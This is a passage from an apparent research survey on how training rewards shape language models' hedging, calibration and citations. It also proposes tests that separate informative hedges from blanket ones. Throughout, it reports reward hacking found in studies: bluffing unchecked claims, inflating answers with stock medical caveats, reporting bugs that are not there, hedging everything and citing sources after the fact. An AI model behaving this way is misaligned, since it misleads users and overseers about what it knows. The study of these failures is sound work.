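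A math problem has a definite answer that both players can argue about. Kenton and colleagues didn't test debate on questions where the right degree of doubt is in dispute. On such questions, a critic rewarded for successful objections could call a firm claim overconfident and a hedged one evasive. The second objection might often succeed, because many judges already mark hedged answers down. The critic would probably need a reward for identifying the right level of certainty. In the math experiments, training a critic to persuade the judge of the truth, whichever side the truth favored, was possible but slow.

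### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

The stronger judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues reduced judge error, but the rubrics had their own problems. The panel of three models compared answers from the medical model trained with that judge to the untrained model's answers. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

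The panel without rubrics rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7. It rated the model lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02). The rubrics help explain the pattern, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a format, and only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

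Safety disclaimers show the effect most clearly. A typical criterion was that the response "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action". The share of such criteria that the model met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest rise in any category, but the panel's safety rating without rubrics fell from 5.76 to 5.61. A judge that applies this criterion perfectly will reward the sentence whether or not the patient has any reason to see a doctor, so a better judge can't stop a policy from learning it as a stock caveat.

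The comparison without rubrics isn't neutral, however, because its prompt asked the panel to rate conciseness, to score factual correctness by the number of false claims, and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. As the model met more of the presence criteria during training, its answers contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly changed, so part of the drop in factual correctness comes from the answers making more claims. On HealthBench questions, where the same model's answers grew only to about 3,400 characters, overall quality fell by just 0.24 points. The rubrics did reward bloat, but the harm depends partly on how much a reader minds length.

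Overall quality still fell less with the better judge. In the medical runs, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The researchers didn't retrain a model with more weight on errors and omissions of doubt, so they haven't shown how much of the remaining loss better criteria would prevent.

### Paying for a claim that nobody checks

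Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, removed judge error by using an exact checker, then deliberately built a flaw into what they rewarded. In their main task, the model must say whether a goal can be derived from a set of facts and if-then rules written in the language Datalog. It can support "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a complete list of what can be derived.

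A valid proof earns 1, but a claim of "derivable" without one still earns $b$. An "underivable" answer earns $r$ if the checker accepts the list and nothing if it doesn't. When the goal is in fact underivable, the honest answer is a gamble and the bluff pays every time. If the model produces a valid list with probability $p$, honesty pays more on average when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

For example, one model had $p = 0.66$. With $r$ set at 1.39 times $b$, the ratio is 0.92, which favors bluffing. Training raised $p$ to 0.77, which makes the ratio 1.07 for the same $r$ and $b$.

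In the second task, the model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. The model gets the reward for answering "correct" without a check, because tests can miss a bug.

The third task is grade-school math, where the safe answer is "I don't know". A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer incurs a penalty. The model was right about 70% of the time, so the rule predicts that it will stop answering once the penalty exceeds about 2.3. When the study's ratios are converted to this scale, the model kept answering at a penalty of about 3, but a penalty of about 9 trained it to say "I don't know" to nearly every problem, even though it would have answered about 70% of them correctly.

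Across seven combinations of model and task, no run above the threshold ended in bluffing. Some runs below it recovered, because the checker rewarded only valid lists and the model got better at writing them before it stopped trying. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker stayed honest or returned to honesty, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. An accurate checker can therefore prevent or reverse collapse when the reward is slightly below the threshold, but only within a narrow band. With proofs two levels deep, every run at a ratio of 0.80 collapsed even with the checker.

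Early in training, the simple rule is too optimistic. A fuller condition is

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate weighted toward questions on which the model still wavers, and $\kappa$ is the pull from questions where the unchecked answer is right. As the model learns to say "derivable" on derivable problems, the habit spreads to the others. This pull fades once the model has settled the derivable ones, so runs just above the threshold first became less honest and then recovered.

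Rewarding honesty too heavily also backfired. At a ratio of 3, the two code models learned to report bugs that weren't there. They called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. A large bonus for warranted hedges could similarly teach an assistant to hedge well-supported claims.

Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with large rewards for checked answers and cutting them once the model's success rate has improved enough to satisfy the rule at the lower reward. On proofs three levels deep, three runs with this schedule ended 78% to 82% honest, while three that had the lower reward from the start ended at 20% to 47%. The high-reward phase in that test gave no reward for unproved claims. Where a checker can verify both answers, it is simpler to keep verifying both. The schedule is more useful for claims such as "this program has no bugs", which a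 test can refute but not confirm.

The models that collapsed still represented the difference between derivable and underivable problems. A linear classifier fitted to a model's internal activations before reinforcement learning could still separate the two afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The reward had changed the models' reports much more than their ability to distinguish the problems. The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the measured thresholds depend on one or two runs.

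A reward can favor hedging even if the judge never misreads a source. Suppose it gives 0.5 for any hedged claim, 1 for a firm claim with a supporting source, and 0 for a firm claim whose source doesn't support it. A model that finds a supporting source 40% of the time averages 0.4 by making firm claims and 0.5 by hedging, so it does best to hedge everything. Raising the reward for supported firm claims to 1.5 would reverse the incentive for this model, but not for one that finds a supporting source 30% of the time. To stop hedging from being a safe option, the judge would have to check whether each hedge is warranted.

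## Tests that tell informative hedging from blanket hedging

Checking every hedge during training is expensive, and the judge that does it may be wrong, so developers also need ways to test whether a trained model's hedges are informative. Calibration error, the usual measure, isn't enough because a model can get a perfect score by hedging everything equally.

### Calibration error and resolution

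Suppose two models make the same 100 claims, of which 70 are true. Model A gives every claim a confidence of 0.7. Model B gives 60 claims a confidence of 0.9, and 54 of them are true. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.4, and 16 of them are true. Both models have zero calibration error, since the share of true claims matches the stated confidence at every level, but only Model B's confidence levels help readers decide which claims to check.

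The Brier score, where lower is better, does separate the models. It is 0.21 for Model A and 0.15 for Model B. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 explains the difference:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(c_k-o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of claims at confidence level $c_k$, $o_k$ is the share of those claims that are true, and $\bar{o}$ is the share of all $N$ claims that are true. The first term is the calibration error in squared form. The second is resolution, which measures how far stated confidence separates true claims from false ones. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on $\bar{o}$ and is 0.21 for both models. Model A's resolution is zero because it gives every claim the same confidence. Model B's is $0.6 \times 0.2^2 + 0.4 \times 0.3^2 = 0.06$, which accounts for its better score.

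| Model | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every claim at 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B: 60 claims at 0.9, 40 at 0.4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| B's groups stated at 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.069 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.219 |
| B without its 40 doubtful claims | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| A plus 40 obvious truths at 1.0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.168 | 0.15 |

The third model is overconfident and has the worst Brier score, but its wording separates the claims as well as Model B's does. A developer could fix it by lowering its two confidence levels, but no such adjustment would help Model A.

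The same contrast appears in real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares ways of measuring the confidence of small Qwen2.5 models. On 842 questions, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement among repeated answers (0.033 vs. 0.068). But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 vs. 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 vs. 0.171). Stated confidence looked well calibrated because, after recalibration, it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%.

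Hedging words can have the same weakness. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to hedge if it was uncertain, its wording had a calibration error of 0.21 on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, compared with 0.32 for its numerical confidence. But the wording was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.74 for the numbers.

When calibration improves during training, a developer can check whether the model merely became more cautious overall by recalibrating the confidence scores from before and after training, then comparing them. If training moved every score toward 0.5 by the same rule, recalibration undoes the change and the improvement disappears. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses this reasoning in an experiment with 300 novices who judged images of blood cells. Those who had seen an AI's cautious probabilities reduced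 their calibration error by 0.020, from 0.063. Their resolution rose by only 0.010, which was not clearly more than in the other groups, so much of what they learned was probably general caution.

Measuring resolution takes a fairly large sample. If a model assigned 100 claims at random to ten confidence levels, and 70 of the claims were true, its resolution would average about 0.02, a third of Model B's. Shuffling the confidence scores many times shows how much resolution chance would produce.

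### Changing the evidence

An informative hedge should change when the evidence does. The test is to ask the same question with and without the passage that settles it, then compare how certain the answers sound. A blanket hedge will be the same in both. Irrelevant edits serve as a control, since they should not change how certain the answer sounds.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026), which trains models to make calibrated decisions, reports how edits to the text changed the models' probabilities. Removing supporting text lowered the probability of the supported answer in 90% to 97% of cases, by an average of 0.29 to 0.61 depending on the model. Irrelevant edits changed the average by at most 0.015. This is a good result, but the probabilities were read directly from the models. A model could pass this test and still write "probably" every time, so a test of hedging has to score the wording.

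How much a model's confidence should change is harder to specify. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that cutting a video from 18 frames to six changed a model's confidence by less than 6%. The paper treats a 67% fall, proportional to the frames removed, as the ideal. That seems too strict, since six frames may still show the answer.

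A better standard is the change in the model's success rate. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) compares pairs of evidence states, $s$ and $t$, for the same problem and averages

$$\left|(c_t-c_s)-(p_t-p_s)\right|$$

where $c$ is confidence and $p$ is the rate of success. Suppose that removing a passage lowers success from 0.9 to 0.3 and confidence from 0.9 to 0.7. The error is 0.4. A model with unchanging confidence would have an error of 0.6. The study also calculates a correlation that gives no credit to confidence that rises by the same amount whenever anyone adds evidence.

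When evidence arrives one study at a time, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures each study's effect as the change in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.73 counts about as much as one from 0.90 to 0.96. This makes it easier to compare models that start with different beliefs.

Copies are another useful control, because a second copy of a source adds no evidence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) tested whether copying a record shifted decisions by no more than 5 points, and none of the eight combinations of model and subject passed. A model that becomes more certain whenever its prompt has more supporting text could therefore do well on a test that only adds or removes passages.

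The test should also include conflicting evidence. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) lowered its confidence when information was missing but did not respond appropriately when the evidence conflicted. Even a model that responds to every change in the evidence may trust the wrong source. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports that research agents adopted a false conclusion from a single planted document, often on tasks they had previously solved.

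Developers can also hold the evidence fixed and change the request. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers. A coding model counted qualifications that the original paragraph didn't support. When the prompt asked only for polishing, no model added them. When it asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30 of them per 100 words in paragraphs that analyzed results, compared with 0.04 in the originals. The models had the same evidence both times, so the request must have caused the difference.

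### Removing and shuffling citations

A quick test for citation padding is to shuffle an answer's citations among its claims and rerun the support detector. If each source supports a particular claim, the score should drop sharply. If the score barely changes, either the sources are general enough to fit any of the claims, or the detector accepts any source on the right topic. No published study seems to have used this test on a policy trained for citations.

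A source can support an answer without having influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) therefore defines a faithful citation as one the model relied on, and gives two conditions for it. If someone alters the relevant information in the source, the model should change its statement or rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does. A model that also knows the fact from memory can reasonably keep the claim after the source is altered, but not the citation.

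Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to make citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) measures how often search agents cite a source for a statement that the source didn't produce, and compares agents trained by reinforcement learning with the models they came from. For two of the agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, the rate changed by between −1.6 and +4.3 points on four datasets, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. This is unsurprising, because their rewards didn't depend on whether a cited passage had produced the sentence.

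These tests assume that the cited sources exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the systems it tested fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. A program should check for dead or invented links first and count them as failures instead of leaving them out of the average.

### Comparing settled and doubtful claims

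Hedges should be rare on settled claims and common on doubtful ones. To test this, a developer can take claims that experts have already sorted into these two groups and count the hedges in each group before and after training. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the hedge rate was 13.6 points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. If training raised both rates by 40 points, the model would sound much less certain, but the gap would be the same.

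Liao and colleagues had two doctoral students read the full papers and judge whether the results supported the claims that GPT-6 Astra had changed. The students agreed that 18 changes were retractions, and none of those affected a claim that both considered supported. They also checked 60 added qualifications, mostly from GPT-6 Astra, and both called 36 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong. A single hedge rate would have hidden the difference between the well-aimed retractions and the mostly redundant qualifications.

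Sorting the claims is the difficult part. When Liao and colleagues had a language model sort them from a summary of each paper's evidence, two other students agreed with nine of its 12 "supported" labels but none of its 12 "overstated" labels. A test of hedging based on those labels would have been meaningless.

Matched questions avoid some of this difficulty. *HLE-Verified* (2026) compares models' confidence on faulty questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic benchmark, with their confidence on the same questions after experts repaired them. Confidence rose by 1.83 to 11.08 points, depending on the model. Confidence should rise when a faulty question is repaired, but some of the rises are small, and the repaired questions may also be easier to answer.

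A model can pass a simple version of the test by learning which subjects tend to be uncertain. It might hedge every claim about nutrition and none about arithmetic, without distinguishing strong nutritional findings from weak ones. The test should therefore also compare settled and doubtful claims from the same subject. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* similarly checks whether confidence separates easier from harder problems that come with the same kind of evidence.

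### Measuring repeated caveats

A developer can look for stock caveats by collecting the caveats from answers to unrelated questions, grouping those with nearly the same meaning, and tracking how many answers contain the most common one. A steep rise during training would suggest that the model had learned a phrase that earns reward in almost any answer.

Pattern matching can count stock caveats if the patterns are broad enough. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) used it, along with manual review, to count phrases such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The count excluded advice to consult a doctor, which was reasonable because the study was about disclaimers about a model's limits. But that advice is the caveat that spread in the medical training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, so this count would have missed it.

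Caveats are harder to disguise when coders classify them by function. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of formulaic phrasing in research papers, has a category for sentences in which authors decline to make a stronger claim about their own work. Its coders agreed closely on which sentences belonged in that category.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) uses a statistical test to study models whose reasoning turns into a template during reinforcement learning. It compares how likely a piece of reasoning is after its own prompt with how likely it is after other prompts. If the two are nearly equal, the reasoning has little to do with the question. The same calculation would work for caveats. A warning that a trial had only 40 patients is likely only after a question about that trial, while "individual results may vary" fits almost any medical question. No published study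 seems to apply this measure to caveats or track their repetition while a hedge detector supplies the reward.

Repeated caveats aren't always bad, since some warnings belong in every answer about a dangerous drug. A caveat can also be specific to its paragraph and still add nothing. Liao and colleagues had students check qualifications that models had written for particular paragraphs, and most were redundant. A search for repeated phrases could have missed them.

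### Scoring with a detector kept out of training

If a trained mapper supplies the reward, a model judge or a group of people can separately score samples of the same answers. If the assistant is gaming the mapper, the reward should rise faster than the second score. Mahmoud and colleagues found such a gap for rubrics using a reference panel, but there seems to be no comparable experiment for hedge detectors.

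The two detectors will disagree before training starts, so the warning sign is a gap that grows during training. On Tao and colleagues' test sentences, GPT-5 with an older prompt for rating decisiveness was typically off by about 17 points out of 100, more than twice the error of their mapper. The detectors also have to remain accurate as the policy changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked this by using the answer key to label every answer from a training run. Their judge separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.943 for the general-purpose judge.

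Different measures of a model's internal confidence also give different results. Gani and colleagues estimated the average confidence of the reasoning model QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam at 0.82 from hidden states, 0.61 from the probabilities of individual words and 0.70 from repeated sampling. A conclusion about faithful hedging could therefore depend on which measure the developer chose.

The second detector can test what the model does when wrong answers are penalized, without reading its wording. Ghosh and colleagues offered +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass, so passing makes sense only when the chance of being right is below two-thirds. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had claimed at least 90% confidence, so their stated confidence and their choices can't both have been reliable signs of what they knew. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal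 Confidence?* (2026) describes a different mismatch. As the penalty for errors rose, the models' confidence scores stayed about as informative, but the models failed to use them to decide when to abstain.

A second detector adds little if it shares the first one's bias. Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the unsupported qualifications from revised paragraphs. Two AI reviewers from different developers both scored the shorter versions lower, by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. Their agreement did not show that the qualifications helped readers. Some of the drop may reflect lost content, since scores fell further when a larger share of the words was removed.

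### Counting the correct claims lost

A model that drops its doubtful claims can improve its Brier score. In the example above, deleting Model B's 40 doubtful claims lowers the score from 0.15 to 0.09, but readers lose 16 true statements. The test is to ask the original and trained models the same questions and count the correct claims that disappear or become too vague to use.

The share of true claims among those cut shows whether the model cut selectively. Forty claims chosen at random from the example would include about 28 true ones, so losing only 16 true ones suggests that the model chose reasonably well. Whether the cuts were worthwhile depends on how much harm the 24 false claims would have done.

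Wang and colleagues' coverage score, which dropped under their strict support reward, closely resembles this test. Ghosh and colleagues instead require the model to answer the questions it declined. A wrong answer means the model was justified in declining, while a correct one suggests it withheld something it knew, though some correct answers will be lucky guesses.

A plain count gives a trivial fact the same weight as an essential one. It also requires someone to know which claims are correct, so it works better on a fixed test set than in open conversation.

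### Asking readers to decide

The most direct test is whether the hedges improve the decisions people make using the answer. One group reads the answer as written, a second reads it without hedges, and a third reads it with the same hedges moved to randomly chosen claims. If the third group does as well as the first, the placement of the hedges isn't helping.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the effect of hedges depends on where they are placed. When the researchers hedged every wrong turn and no right ones in an AI's side of a dialogue, people's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the right turns hardly changed. In another version, the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, and 69% of them fell on wrong turns. Acceptance of the wrong turns it hedged fell from 57% to 41%, which wasn't statistically significant.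 Acceptance of the right turns it hedged fell from 87% to 49%. This last comparison was only descriptive, but it suggests that misplaced hedges can lead readers to reject a lot of good information.

Comprehension questions can tell informative hedging from blanket hedging only if their answers depend on the hedges. Liao and colleagues asked four doctoral students to read GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs. The versions written to satisfy reviewers took more effort to read, by 1.05 points on a 7-point scale, and made the authors seem less certain. But the students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the results couldn't show whether the qualifications had improved or harmed understanding. It would be better to ask readers how likely the finding is to hold in a new experiment.

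Hedging can also help readers while misrepresenting how accurate the model is. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the AI was 94% accurate, and its original probabilities were too cautious for that accuracy. People who saw those probabilities made better calibrated judgments afterward, without the AI, while people who saw well-calibrated probabilities didn't improve. The participants were novices who had been overconfident, so the extra caution suited them. A test with overconfident novices might therefore favor a model that hedges too much, and that model could hinder a more careful reader.

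### When a test becomes part of the reward

Adding one of these tests to the reward makes it a target, so the model may learn to pass it without hedging better. The Brier score is a good candidate in one respect, because it is a proper scoring rule and a model does best on any given claim by stating the claim's true probability. But a model that writes freely chooses which claims to make. If Model A adds 40 obvious truths with complete confidence, its average Brier score falls to 0.15, the same as Model B's, and its readers still can't tell which of the original claims are doubtful. The reward should therefore cover a fixed set of questions or claims.

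Varying the evidence during training can help if the training target is right. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, a confidence estimator trained on several evidence states outperformed one trained only on full evidence on every measure and dataset, even with the same number of updates. Unlike a policy, though, the estimator could not change answers to earn more reward. A policy might learn to recognize the edits, a risk that also applies to the perturbation test Ma and colleagues use for search agents.

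Penalizing repeated caveats would probably lead a model to paraphrase them, much as the insurance model changed languages to avoid a penalty on copying. Rewarding high scores from AI reviewers could be worse, since those reviewers prefer qualifications that are mostly redundant. Liao and colleagues advise against using such scores to select or train revisions without checking the qualifications against the evidence. Selecting the highest-scoring of many trained versions also optimizes for the test, even if the score is never part of the reward.

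A reader test can be used in training if different readers do the final evaluation. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band and colleagues trained a small network to forecast answers from a text and used it as the reader during reinforcement learning. A KL penalty limited how far the policy could adapt to that network's quirks. They then tested the policy with human readers and with readers simulated by a language model. If the improvement had appeared only with the training reader, that would have suggested gaming.

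Running many tests makes false alarms likely. If a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level on a model with no problems, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Automated searches for odd behavior are worse. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, found that between 40% and 95% of the patterns such searches reported were false. A statistical correction brought the share of false patterns close to the 10% target but reduced the number of real patterns found by an average of 36%. For a few known risks, such as stock caveats and lost claims, it is simpler to choose the tests before training and recheck any alarming result on new questions.
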